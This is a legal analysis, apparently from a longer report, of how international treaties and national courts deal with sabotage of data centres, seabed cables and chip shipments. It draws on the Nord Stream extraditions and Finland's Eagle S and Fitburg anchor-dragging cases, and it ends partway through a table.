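Despite its name, the Convention does not require a terrorist motive. Under Article 2, a person commits the offence by unlawfully and intentionally delivering, placing, discharging or detonating an "explosive or other lethal device" in, into or against a protected target. The person must also intend to cause either death or serious injury, or extensive destruction that results in or is likely to result in major economic loss. The economic alternative suits data centres because they have few staff. A bomb that wrecked an unoccupied hall of accelerators would easily meet it, but one that destroyed a guard hut probably would not.

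The Convention protects places of public use, public transport systems, State or government facilities, and infrastructure facilities. Under Article 1, an *infrastructure facility* can belong to the State or to a private owner, but it must supply services that benefit the public. The examples given are communications, energy, fuel, water and sewage. A cloud data centre that carries telephone traffic and hospital records fits this definition well. One that runs a chatbot for millions of people probably fits too, though a defence lawyer would argue that selling a product is not the same as providing a public service.

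A hall used only to train AI models is a harder case. During training, its only user is the company that runs it, and the public might not notice for months if it stopped. The best argument for including it is that training is an early stage of a service that later reaches the public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, or BGH) accepted a comparable argument about gas in *StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling on the Nord Stream pipelines. It held that the pipelines served the public energy supply under section 316b of the German Criminal Code, even though the gas had to pass through other installations before it reached consumers, one pipeline had never begun deliveries, and the other was shut for maintenance. But the gas had a known public use, whereas a company may never release the model it trains. Courts also tend to read criminal provisions narrowly, so a hall used only for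 training probably falls outside the definition.

The case for a chip plant is weaker still, because it makes goods, not services. Either building might instead count as a State or government facility if officials use it for their work. It is unclear whether only logging in to its servers from elsewhere counts as use.

Article 3 of the Convention also excludes purely domestic cases, in which the crime takes place in one State, the suspect and victims are its nationals, the suspect is found there, and no other State has a basis for jurisdiction under Article 6. If an American bombs an American company's data hall in Virginia and the police catch him there, the Convention adds almost nothing. If he escapes to Mexico, the exclusion no longer applies. The text does not specify whether a company's foreign shareholders count as victims.

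Article 19 excludes from the Convention the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, which the law of armed conflict governs. It also excludes the official acts of a State's military forces at other times, so far as other rules of international law govern those acts. "Military forces" includes people who support them under their formal command, control and responsibility. A petty criminal whom an intelligence service hires through a messaging app is hardly under formal military command, so the Convention probably still covers him. According to the preamble, the exclusion does not make unlawful acts lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws.

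### Four ways to stop a data centre

Assume that the target is a large cloud data centre that qualifies as an infrastructure facility, and that the suspect has fled abroad.

The Convention covers incendiary devices capable of causing death, serious injury or substantial material damage. These include firebombs, such as a bottle of petrol with a burning rag. It is less clear whether loose petrol, which the Leyton arsonists used, counts as a device, so arson committed with it may fall outside the Convention.

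An *explosive drone* is the easiest case because it delivers an explosive device against the building, and the pilot's distance makes no difference. If a State's armed forces launched it, however, Article 19 would probably exclude the attack.

The Convention does not cover cutting the power supply with tools, however great the loss, because a tool such as a saw is neither explosive nor incendiary. It probably does not cover rifle fire at a transformer either. If a saboteur bombed a substation that also supplied the nearby town, the Convention would apply because the substation is an energy facility, even if the data centre itself did not qualify as a protected target.

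*Malware that disables the cooling* is also outside it, because malicious code is not an explosive, incendiary or toxic device, even though it may ruin the servers. The relevant treaties for this attack are those on cybercrime.

### Malware and the cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, requires its parties to criminalise two acts that fit the cooling attack. Article 4 covers intentionally damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing computer data without right, although a party may limit the offence to cases of serious harm. Article 5 covers seriously hindering the functioning of a computer system by entering, transmitting, damaging or altering data. The controllers that run pumps and chillers are computer systems, so an attacker who changes their temperature settings alters data, and also hinders a system if the controllers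 stop working properly. Someone who shuts the coolant valves by hand commits neither offence. The prosecutor does not have to show that the servers broke or that they served the public, so a data centre used only to train AI models has the same protection as a telephone exchange.

The duty to prosecute or extradite is narrower for cybercrime than for bombings. Under Article 24 of the Budapest Convention, a State that refuses extradition must submit the case to its own prosecutors only if the requesting State asks it to, and only if it refused because the suspect is its national or because it considers that it has jurisdiction itself. If Brazil refused to extradite a Canadian hacker to Portugal because of Portuguese prison conditions, the treaty might not require Brazil to submit his case to its prosecutors.

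About 80 States were parties at the end of 2025, including the United States, Britain, Japan and nearly all members of the European Union. Russia, China, India and the Gulf monarchies were not.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could eventually bind many of those States. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and some 70 States, including Russia and China, signed it, most of them when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The offences in Articles 9 and 10 are much like those in the Budapest Convention. A State that refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its national must, if asked, submit the case for prosecution. But signatories do not take on this duty until they ratify the treaty and it enters into force, which requires 40 ratifications. At the end of 2025 it was far short of that number.

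### The Nord Stream extraditions

The Nord Stream explosions are the best recent test of cooperation over infrastructure sabotage. On 26 September 2022, they ruptured three of the four lines of the Nord Stream 1 and 2 gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea. German investigators believe that seven people sailed from the island of Rügen on a rented yacht, the *Andromeda*. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), divers attached four time bombs of at least 14 kilograms each to pipes 70 to 80 metres down, in the exclusive economic zones of Denmark and Sweden. The court considered it highly probable that a foreign State had ordered the attack. Ukraine denies any involvement.

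Germany sought the suspects with European Arrest Warrants, which are stronger than either kind of treaty. A court in one EU member State must normally surrender a suspect to another member State within strict time limits, even if the suspect is a citizen of the court's own State. For 32 categories of serious crime, including sabotage, it must do so without checking whether the act is also a crime under its own law (*double criminality*).

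Polish police detained one suspect in the Nord Stream blast, the diver Volodymyr Zhuravliov, in September 2025. Wahl (2026), in *Extradition for Nord Stream Pipeline Blast*, explains why the Regional Court in Warsaw refused to surrender him on 17 October. The court reasoned that anything he did would have been part of Ukraine's just defensive war and therefore not a crime under Polish law, so the requirement of double criminality was not met. It added that Germany had no jurisdiction, which belonged to an international tribunal on armed conflict at sea or a special UN tribunal.

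Neither ground is convincing. Germany had issued its warrants for sabotage, one of the categories exempt from the double criminality test. The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, so a just cause does not by itself make a target lawful. No tribunal of the kind the court described exists. Prosecutors did not appeal, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said it was not in Poland's interest to prosecute or extradite the man.

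If the Terrorist Bombings Convention had applied, Poland would have had to either extradite the diver or prosecute him. The saboteurs used explosives to destroy pipelines that carried fuel, but Article 19 probably excludes an attack by Ukrainian military personnel during the war with Russia. The Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol also require States to prosecute or extradite, but only for "grave breaches", and an attack on civilian property that kills or injures nobody is not normally one of them. After the Warsaw court refused the warrant, no treaty appears to have obliged Poland to put the diver on trial.

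Italy, by contrast, surrendered a suspect. In August 2025, its police arrested Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian officer whom German investigators regard as the leader of the group, near Rimini. The Court of Appeal in Bologna authorised his surrender, but the Supreme Court annulled the decision on 15 October. *(Non-)Extradition in the Nord Stream Case* (Canestrini, 2025) explains that the Bologna court had reclassified the alleged sabotage as terrorism for procedural purposes and made Kuznietsov attend his hearing by video link. The Supreme Court held that Germany's classification bound Italian judges. The Bologna court repeated the hearing with Kuznietsov in the room and again ordered his surrender. The Supreme Court upheld that order on 19 November, and he reached Germany on 27 November.

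Kuznietsov had also claimed *functional immunity*, which protects people from foreign courts for what they do on behalf of their State. His defence lawyer, Canestrini, writes that the Supreme Court did not engage with the substance of this claim. Bulin's *“Nord Stream” sabotage* gives a fuller account, also from Canestrini, in which the court found immunity unproven, mainly because Germany had not confirmed that the operation was military and no Ukrainian authority had recognised it as such. Ukraine's human rights commissioner had confirmed only that Kuznietsov was serving in the armed forces at the time. The court also held that a 2021 change in Italian law removed the political nature of an offence as a separate ground for refusing a European warrant.

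On 10 December 2025, the BGH addressed immunity when it rejected Kuznietsov's complaint against his detention. It accepted that he had probably acted for a foreign State and so would normally have immunity. But it recognised an exception for violence directed by intelligence services that infringes another State's sovereignty, including covert sabotage in which nobody is hurt. It cited as an example the *Rainbow Warrior*, the Greenpeace ship that French agents sank in Auckland in 1985. The defence argued that the exception covers only acts on foreign soil, and that these bombs had gone off in international waters. The court held that the attack had still infringed German sovereignty, partly because Germany had a right to lay pipelines there and partly because the pipes also stopped working on German territory.

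The court established jurisdiction in much the same way. Each pipeline is a single structure that ends at Lubmin on the German coast, so the sections in Germany became useless when the bombs ruptured it near Bornholm. This reasoning would fit a seabed cable that lands in Germany. It would be hard to extend to the hall in Lisbon, even if German hospitals relied on its servers, because no part of the building is in Germany. The court had an additional ground for the explosion charge, since German law punishes that offence wherever it takes place. A man who blew up the Lisbon hall could therefore face trial in Germany if the police found him there.

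Kuznietsov also claimed the privilege that protects lawful combatants from trial. The court rejected the claim because the crew had probably posed as civilians, and because the pipelines were civilian objects even if Russia spent the gas revenue on its war.

These rulings on immunity and privilege are provisional, because the court was reviewing only his detention. The exception to immunity is also open to challenge. The BGH had already stated it in *StB 54/24* (2024), a spying case, and much of the State practice it cites consists of German judgments. Walther (2025) criticises as deficient the court's customary-law reasoning on a related exception for international crimes. A court in another country could reasonably ask for wider evidence before denying immunity to a foreign agent who had burned a data centre.

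### The trial in Hamburg and the case in Croatia

Germany charged Kuznietsov in the summer of 2026, and his trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. The main charge is now the war crime of attacking civilian objects. He is also charged with causing an explosion, destroying structures and disrupting public services. Prosecutors say he acted on the orders of Ukrainian State authorities (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). He denies the charges. His lawyers asked the court to end the case, arguing that his duty of military secrecy prevents him from defending himself freely. *В Гамбурге продолжился суд по делу о подрыве «Северных потоков»* (72news.ru, 2026) reports that the judges refused because other States' rules do not bind German courts. By early December the court had held nearly a third of the planned hearings. *Следствие подвели* (Boikov and Kostina,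 2026) reports that the trial will run until June 2027 and that the court has set no date for a verdict.

The change of charge has given the defence a new argument. Under the rule of *speciality*, a State may generally try a surrendered suspect only for the offence for which he was surrendered. The Italian courts surrendered Kuznietsov for sabotage, and DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream* reports one of his lawyers' objection that nobody mentioned a war crime at the time. The objection could succeed, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Leymann and Pustovarov* (2008) that a State may alter the description of an offence if its nature stays the same, and the new charge concerns the same bombs, pipelines and date. Germany also had a reason to change the charge, because the BGH had doubted whether the saboteurs meant to undermine German security,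 as the German sabotage offence requires.

Zhuravliov's case has also reopened, because Poland's refusal to surrender him did not cancel Germany's warrant in other countries. Croatian police detained him in August 2026, and a court in Pula approved his surrender in September. On 23 November the High Criminal Court overturned that decision as premature, according to his lawyers in the Kyiv Independent's *Croatian court overturns extradition ruling against Ukrainian suspect in Nord Stream sabotage*. The High Criminal Court told the Pula court to ask Germany to clarify its two warrants, the charges and the scope of the proceedings.

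### Where a suspect is safe

Both men could be arrested because they travelled within the European Union. Had they stayed in Ukraine, it could not have extradited them to Germany, because Article 25 of its constitution forbids surrendering citizens to another State. Russia and China also refuse to extradite their nationals, and Germany surrenders its own only to EU members and international courts. Where a treaty applies, the home State must instead submit the case to its own prosecutors. This works tolerably well when the home State is embarrassed by the crime, but if it ordered the crime, its prosecutors are unlikely to bring charges.

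Many attacks fall under no treaty. The most serious gap concerns Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, belongs to neither the Terrorist Bombings Convention nor the Budapest Convention, and has few extradition treaties. If someone bombed a TSMC plant there and fled, Taiwan could not invoke either convention to demand his return. A State party that found him might still have a duty to act, for example if he were a national of another party, but only if the plant counted as a protected target. If he had instead wrecked the lithography machines with a hammer, neither convention would apply anywhere, and Taiwan would depend on the goodwill of the State where he was hiding.

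Joining a treaty does not remove a State agent's immunity either. In the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), which concerned a Congolese foreign minister, the International Court of Justice held that treaty duties to prosecute or extradite leave immunities under customary law intact. A saboteur who claims immunity needs some evidence that he acted for a State, and a government that sent him covertly will often prefer to deny it. Such a denial weakened Kuznietsov's claim in Italy. German judges were willing to infer a State's involvement from the military explosives, the false identity papers and the skill of the crew, so the outcome there depended on whether the exception to immunity for covert violence is valid law.

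## Foreign ships and seabed cables: who may board, arrest and try

Treaties on prosecution and extradition help only once a suspect has reached some State's territory. A saboteur at sea is usually aboard a foreign ship, which the coastal State may have no right to board, and he can sail home without entering any country that wants to try him. Nearly all the experience with this problem comes from seabed cables, which carry almost all data between continents and link data centres to their users and to one another. A ship can break a cable by dragging its anchor across it. A break seldom cuts off a data centre on the mainland, because operators reroute the traffic through other cables. On an island with few cables, such as Taiwan, several breaks at once could isolate a data centre.

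### What the Law of the Sea Convention allows

The flag State's exclusive jurisdiction under Article 92 of the Convention generally applies in the exclusive economic zone as well as on the high seas. Finnish officers who suspect a foreign ship of breaking a cable in Finland's zone may follow it, film it and question the crew by radio, but they normally need the flag State's consent to board it. Article 73 lets a coastal State board foreign fishing boats in its zone and arrest their crews for breaking its fisheries laws, and Article 220 lets it detain ships in some cases of serious pollution. No article gives it a similar power to protect cables. Lawyers still dispute whether Article 92 also stops the coastal State from applying its criminal law to the crew if they later enter its territory.

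Article 97 exists because of the 1927 *Lotus* judgment. The Permanent Court let Turkey try the French ship's officer of the watch, partly because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. Seafarers and shipowners disliked the result because it exposed an officer to prosecution in any country whose ship he hit. A 1952 convention on collisions reversed it, and the new rule was repeated in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and then in Article 97.

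Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies to a collision "or any other incident of navigation". Only the flag State or the accused's State of nationality may then prosecute the master or crew, and only the flag State may order the ship's arrest or detention, even as part of an investigation. The Convention does not define "incident of navigation", but if breaking a cable is one, the coastal State can't try the crew even when it already has them in custody.

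Article 110 does not list sabotage as a ground for boarding, so a coastal State can use it against a suspected cable-breaker only if another ground applies, most plausibly that the ship has no nationality. The State's officers may then check the ship's papers and, if doubts remain, search the ship. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding State must pay for any loss.

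The Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables, signed in Paris in 1884, allows a warship of any party to demand proof of nationality from a ship it suspects of breaking a cable and to record the facts, but not to arrest anyone. The US Navy used this power in February 1959 after a series of breaks in transatlantic cables. Sailors from the *Roy O. Hale* boarded the Soviet trawler *Novorossiisk* off Newfoundland, inspected its papers and left. Neither the 1958 Convention on the High Seas nor the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea repeats the power. The 1884 treaty still binds some 40 States, but not China.

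Article 113, which derives from the same treaty, requires every State to make it an offence for ships flying its flag, and people under its jurisdiction, to damage a cable or pipeline beneath the high seas wilfully or through culpable negligence. It excuses crews who were trying to save their lives or their ship. The article gives a coastal State no power over foreign ships and sets no minimum penalty. Unlike the Terrorist Bombings Convention, it does not oblige States to prosecute or extradite. Lott writes that only a small minority of States have implemented it, and some of those set light penalties. Finland's cable protection act provides only for a fine, unless another law is stricter, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgment summaries. The American statute, from 1888, allows at most two years in prison and a fine of $5,000.

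### The *Eagle S*

On 25 December 2024 the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, was crossing the Gulf of Finland from the Russian port of Ust-Luga to the Mediterranean. It belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet", ageing ships with obscure owners that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) sets out the prosecution's account. The fastenings on the port anchor failed and the anchor fell to the seabed. The ship's speed and engine revolutions dropped sharply, but it carried on. At 12.26 the anchor damaged EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. At 15.20 the Finnish authorities called the ship to ask about its anchors, and the officers answered that both were up and secured. Between 18.04 and 18.44 the anchor damaged four telecommunications cables, including C-Lion1, which runs from Finland to Germany.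 The crew pulled up the chain on Finnish orders at about 18.50, after dragging the anchor for roughly 90 kilometres.

Armed police and border guards then boarded by helicopter. Finland charged the captain and two officers, who came from Georgia and India, with aggravated criminal mischief (some English translations call it aggravated sabotage) and aggravated interference with communications. Prosecutors argued that the anchor gear was so visibly worn and rusted that the officers must have expected it to fail, and that they then ignored obvious signs of dragging. Prosecutors did not claim that the men meant to break cables. The officers blamed the loss of speed on engine trouble and bad weather. One said he had answered the call in good faith, because nobody had lowered the anchor since departure. All three denied that Finland had jurisdiction.

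On 3 October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case. According to its summary, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), the disruption to energy supplies and telecommunications was not serious enough for criminal mischief, but the damage had caused very serious economic losses in Finland, enough for the alternative charge of aggravated criminal damage. The court nevertheless classified the event as an incident of navigation, because the anchor had fallen when its fastenings failed and the alleged negligence concerned the officers' duties on board. Under Article 97, this meant that only the courts of the Cook Islands, Georgia or India could try the case. The court also ordered the Finnish authorities to pay €195,000 of the sailors' legal fees, Kyiv Post reported, and the three men went home.

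The prosecutors appealed, as did Fingrid and Elering, the grid companies that own EstLink 2 (Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hovioikeus kumosi käräjäoikeuden päätöksen*). On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the dismissal. According to the CML CMI Database, the court started from the rule that a crime is committed in Finland if its consequences occur there, and found the same rule in international law. It held that Article 92 did not displace this rule, because the article does not determine which State's criminal law applies when an act aboard a ship takes effect on another State's territory. Finland and the Cook Islands therefore both had jurisdiction, unless Article 97 removed Finland's.

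The court accepted that the anchor's unexpected fall and the resulting damage could count as an incident, but it read "incident" as something comparable to a collision, whose consequences nobody intends. After 15.20 the crew gave false information and dragged the anchor for more than three hours without slowing down or checking it. If they had stopped, at least the last four cables would have survived. The court concluded that Article 97 did not apply because of this conduct. It then chose between the two States under Article 59, which calls for an equitable solution where the Convention does not allocate a right in the economic zone. It preferred Finland because of the extent of the harm there.

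The ruling is weakest on EstLink 2, which the anchor hit almost three hours before the 15.20 call. The court seems to have treated the whole day as one course of conduct. If a higher court considered the events before the call separately, the damage to EstLink 2 might still count as an incident of navigation, and the claims for most of the money at stake would then fail too. Fingrid and Elering are claiming €55.3 million for repairs and €50 million for lost earnings, and the telecommunications company Elisa about €287,000.

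The captain, the officers and the shipping company have asked the Supreme Court for leave to appeal, as Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) and LB.ua's *операція проти судна Eagle S* (2026) reported in late October. The court had not yet decided whether to hear them. If it refuses, the case returns to the District Court for a trial on the facts, but a prosecution is unlikely, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*, because the captain and officers would probably not agree to come back.

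### The *Fitburg*

The *Fitburg*, a Turkish-owned cargo ship registered in St Vincent and the Grenadines, left St Petersburg on 30 December 2025 with Russian steel for Israel. Early the next morning Elisa reported a fault on a cable between Finland and Estonia, and another company, Arelion, soon reported a second. According to The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident*, the Finnish Border Guard contacted the ship, and the crew denied any problem. A helicopter crew then saw that an anchor appeared to be down. The Border Guard told the ship to stop and raise it, police boarded, and the authorities brought the ship into Finnish waters.

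On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court convicted the Russian captain, Andrei Maksimenko, and the Azerbaijani boatswain, Vusal Majidov, of aggravated sabotage. According to the Helsinki Times, the court found that the ship had dragged its anchor chain and anchor stock for about 130 kilometres, across nine power and telecommunications cables and a gas pipeline. It damaged two telecommunications cables, and the judges said the rest had survived by chance. The anchor had been secure when the ship left port and the locking mechanism worked, so somebody must have lowered it. The court concluded that this happened before the ship left Russian territorial waters.

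The judges did not decide who had lowered the anchor, and the prosecutors had not accused either man of doing so. The court convicted both men for letting the ship continue when they knew that the anchor was dragging. Majidov also helped to keep it going for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. In Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, says it remains a mystery how the anchor lost its flukes, the parts that dig into the seabed. The judgment hardly discusses this.

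Maksimenko received three years and six months in prison and Majidov two years and ten months. Both terms exceed the minimum of two and a half years that prosecutors had requested. The court also ordered the men to pay about €2 million for damage and investigation costs and had them detained immediately. They had until 7 December 2026 to appeal, according to the Russian news agency Prime. Maksimenko's lawyer said he would appeal, while Majidov had not decided when IceNews published *Telecommunications cable sabotage in Finland* (2026), four days after the verdict.

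### Accident, knowledge and effects in Finland

| | *Eagle S* | *Fitburg* |
|---|---|---|
| How the anchor came down | Worn fastenings failed | Somebody lowered it |
| Distance dragged | About 90 km | About 130 km |
| Damage | One power cable and four telecommunications cables | Two telecommunications cables |
| After the authorities made contact | False answer, then more than three hours of dragging | Denial, then about two hours of dragging |
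| Courts on jurisdiction | District Court: incident of navigation, so no jurisdiction. Court of Appeal: no longer an incident, so Finland may try the case | District Court: intentional acts with consequences in Finland, so Finland may try the case |
| Result so far | No trial on the facts; request for leave before the Supreme Court | Two convictions, open to appeal |

In both cases, contact with the authorities made it hard for the crew to claim ignorance. A coastal State that wants to prosecute should therefore call the ship early, ask specific questions about its anchors and record the answers. But a careful saboteur could still break a single cable, blame the winch and do whatever the authorities told him. Article 97 would probably protect him unless prosecutors could prove that he had lowered the anchor on purpose.

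The damage in the *Fitburg* case occurred in Estonia's economic zone, according to RMF24's *Przez 130 km ciągnęli kotwicę po dnie Bałtyku*, so Finland could not rely on any rights in its own zone. Its jurisdiction depended on the cables coming ashore in Finland. The German Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the Nord Stream pipelines. Lott treats this physical connection as the necessary limit on effects jurisdiction, because a single data cable may carry the traffic of many countries, all of which could otherwise claim jurisdiction. Finland would not have jurisdiction over a ship that cut a cable between Ireland and the United States just because a Finnish data centre relied on that cable.

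The same test causes problems for cables that cross a State's zone without landing there. In November 2024 somebody broke C-Lion1, which connects Finland and Germany, in Sweden's economic zone. On Lott's reasoning, Finland and Germany had a better claim to prosecute than Sweden, although the evidence lay on the seabed off Sweden.

The two District Court rulings are hard to reconcile on how much harm Finland must suffer. The *Eagle S* put a major power cable out of service for about six months, yet the court found too little disruption for criminal mischief. The *Fitburg* damaged only two telecommunications cables, and its captain is in prison for the aggravated form of the same offence. The rulings seem to differ because the *Fitburg* judges counted the danger to all the lines the anchor crossed as well as the damage it did. If the appeal courts reject that approach, prosecutors will have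 to rely on criminal damage instead whenever operators reroute the traffic, as they usually do for data centres.

### The argument over flag-State exclusivity

Both the text and the drafting history support exclusive flag-State jurisdiction. Article 92 uses the word "exclusive", and Article 113 assigns cable damage to the flag State and to States with jurisdiction over the person. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the rule that became Article 97, gave damage to submarine cables as an example of an incident of navigation. This commentary is the best historical evidence on the point, but the Court of Appeal dealt with it rather briefly, holding that it did not change the result.

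Case law also supports them. In *M/V "Norstar"* (2019), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that Italy had breached the freedom of navigation by applying its criminal law to a Panamanian tanker that sold fuel on the high seas, even though the arrest took place in a Spanish port. According to the tribunal, exclusive jurisdiction limits which laws other States may apply as well as where they may board. This conflicts with the Court of Appeal's reading of Article 92. But the tribunal was writing about lawful activities, which do not include breaking a cable deliberately or recklessly.

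The policy argument is that crews need to know which courts can try them. If Finland may prosecute foreign sailors for effects felt in Finland, Russia and China may do the same, and China could apply the same theory to a foreign ship in the South China Sea. Most of the sailors at risk may also be careless rather than hostile. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) cites officials from several European governments who described growing confidence that the Baltic breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. Neither Finnish case required proof that a State was behind the damage, which is a separate question of attribution.

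Opponents reply that Article 113 imposes a duty on flag States but doesn't deprive other States of jurisdiction. Lott cites several scholars who take this view and says a coastal State can base jurisdiction on effects on its territory, the protection of its vital interests or the nationality of the cable's owner. He expects few protests from other States, because laws asserting this jurisdiction fill a gap. The arbitrators in the *Enrica Lexie* case (2020), about Italian marines on a tanker who shot two Indian fishermen, also accepted that two States can have jurisdiction over the same act at sea when it begins on one State's ship and takes effect on the other's.

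The opponents' case is weakest on enforcement. Lott quotes Aurel Sari, another international lawyer, who says that extending criminal law to foreign ships in the economic zone would achieve little without a right to stop them there. Such a right would in effect extend the coastal State's territorial-sea powers into the zone, and Sari considers it an open question whether the Convention permits that. On balance, the Convention seems to let a State try people who knowingly damaged a cable that lands on its coast, once they are lawfully in its custody. The case for boarding their ship in the economic zone against the flag State's wishes is much weaker.

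### How the crews came within reach

The *Eagle S* defence claimed that the tanker had entered Finnish waters only because the Coast Guard directed it there. Kyiv Post's account of the October 2025 ruling treats this as irrelevant. The *Fitburg* also changed course on Finnish orders, and customs officers then found that its steel fell under sanctions against Russia. The captain still faced a case over the cables, but LB.ua reported that customs opened no criminal investigation into the steel because it had entered Finnish territorial waters only on the authorities' orders.

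Both arrests were easier because the masters followed orders into territorial waters, so Finland did not have to stop the ships by force in the exclusive economic zone. If the crews invoked Article 27's limits on arrests aboard passing ships, Finland could answer that these ships were no longer passing through, though a port is still the safest place for an arrest.

An unlawful boarding doesn't always prevent a trial. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a Mexican doctor could be tried even though American agents had arranged his kidnapping. A year later, however, the House of Lords held that English judges may halt a prosecution after an abduction. A State that boards too early may therefore convict the crew and still owe the flag State compensation.

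If a foreign ship refuses to cooperate, the coastal State has few good options. After the Hong Kong-registered *NewNew Polar Bear* broke the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in October 2023, it sailed on through Russian waters, and Finland never boarded it.

The Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3* was suspected of breaking the C-Lion1 seabed cable in November 2024. It anchored in Denmark's economic zone for about a month while Danish patrol ships monitored it. China eventually allowed Swedish, German and Finnish representatives aboard to observe its own inquiry but refused to admit the Swedish prosecutor, and the ship then left.

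The usual solution is to get the flag State's consent, which some treaties, such as the convention on attacks against ships, arrange in advance. A coastal State can also check whether the ship has a valid flag. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* after finding that it was not on the register of Djibouti, whose flag it claimed. A month later Estonia tried to divert another tanker without a valid flag, the *Jaguar*. The crew ignored the orders, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace, and the *Jaguar* continued towards Russia. Estonia had a reasonable legal case for boarding, but the risk of a clash with Russia was too high.

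A coastal State could also board first and plead *necessity*, a defence for a government that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Lott calls the legal basis for enforcement on the high seas unclear and essentially untested. The plea would be strongest while a ship was still dragging its anchor towards more cables, as the *Fitburg* was. It would be much weaker once the anchor was up, because boarding would then serve only to collect evidence and arrest suspects.

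### Flag States that do not prosecute

After the *Eagle S* case was dismissed, Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University, told reporters that a ship with an indifferent flag State could count on "the freedom of navigation to continue to break cables without consequences". It is easy to see why the Cook Islands, where the *Eagle S* was registered, might be indifferent. It has about 15,000 people and earns fees from registering foreign ships, and a strict register risks losing owners to a more relaxed one. The cables, witnesses and financial losses were all on the other side of the world. Finland spent almost €1.4 million on the operation and the police investigation, most of it on overtime and compensation for working hours over Christmas, LB.ua reported.

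Article 97 also lets the accused's own State prosecute, but this helps little if a Russian is accused of damaging Finnish cables. Flag States do sometimes prosecute. In May 2025, about nineteen months after the pipeline break, the Chinese captain of the *NewNew Polar Bear* appeared in a Hong Kong court. He was charged, among other things, with failing to make sure that the ship had enough anchors.

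The Convention offers weak remedies against a flag State that does nothing. Under Article 94, a State with clear grounds to believe that a flag State has failed to control a ship may report the facts, and the flag State must then investigate and act "if appropriate". Lott suggests that a State whose cable a foreign ship has cut could take the flag State to compulsory arbitration for never having made such damage a crime, as Article 113 requires. This could push more States to legislate, but it would do little about a flag State that has a suitable law and never uses it, or whose maximum penalty is a small fine.

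Victims can try to recover their losses from the ship itself. Fingrid and Elering had a seizure order against the *Eagle S* but gave up enforcing it in March 2025, because taking over and maintaining the tanker would probably have cost more than it was worth (Fingrid, 2025). The two companies are left with a €105 million claim against three ship's officers, who almost certainly cannot pay it.

### New laws in Estonia and Taiwan

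Estonia's government has proposed a bill to remove doubt about the country's jurisdiction over foreign ships. It would extend the Penal Code to anyone, of any nationality and on any ship, who damages a cable or pipeline in Estonia's economic zone or on its continental shelf, provided that the line connects to Estonian territory. Individuals could face up to ten years in prison. According to Lott, prosecutors would not have to show that the damage disrupted internet services, so the rerouting of traffic would be no defence. The bill had its first reading in parliament on 8 October 2025. Such a law would have given Estonia its own basis for charging the *Fitburg* crew, since the damage happened in its zone.

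The bill leaves Articles 92 and 97 as they are, and a foreign captain would raise the same objections to jurisdiction as in Helsinki. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a crew that drags an anchor through poor seamanship, if that counts as an incident of navigation. In April 2025 Estonia's parliament separately widened the armed forces' power to use force against ships that threaten seabed infrastructure. A national statute can authorise an officer to act under his own country's law, but it can't give him a right against the flag State that the Convention withholds. Estonia also can't close off the area around the cables, because safety zones are available for offshore platforms but not for cables between countries. Finland has concentrated on practical exercises, and in September 2026 some 300 border guards, soldiers and police rehearsed seizing a ship engaged in sabotage in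 the Baltic, RMF24 reported.

Taiwan obtained its first conviction before Finland did. In February 2025 its coast guard detained the *Hong Tai 58*, a Togo-registered ship with a Chinese crew, after a cable to the Penghu islands broke. In June a court in Tainan sentenced the captain to three years in prison. The break was within 12 nautical miles of the coast, so the judges did not have to decide the question of jurisdiction that divided the Finnish courts.

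In September 2025 Taiwan's cabinet proposed amendments to seven statutes on cables, pipelines, ports and shipping. They would let courts confiscate a ship used to damage a cable, whoever owned it, and penalise ships that switch off or falsify their tracking signals. Confiscation would hurt the owners of old ships more than a prison sentence for a hired captain would. It still depends on catching the ship. In January 2025 the coast guard suspected another foreign-registered freighter, the *Shunxing 39*, of breaking an international cable off Keelung, but rough seas prevented boarding and the ship sailed on to South Korea.

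## Chip shipments by sea, air and road

Servers travel as ordinary freight. Treaties oblige States to prosecute or extradite people who attack the ships and aircraft that carry them, but protect the freight only incidentally. A saboteur who ruins a rack of servers without endangering the vehicle has usually committed only criminal damage, and on the high seas only one or two States may be able to try him for it.

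### One rack from Taiwan to Frankfurt

Suppose a factory near Taipei builds a rack of AI servers for a data centre in Frankfurt. The crated rack weighs 1,500 kilograms and costs $3 million, close to the figures usually given for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 processors. Most freight this valuable flies the whole way, but this rack goes by sea to Singapore on a Panama-flagged container ship. A Singapore-registered cargo aircraft then takes it to Frankfurt, and a lorry delivers it. The saboteur is again Canadian.

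| Where he damages the rack | States whose criminal law can apply | Who can arrest him there |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry in Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwanese police |
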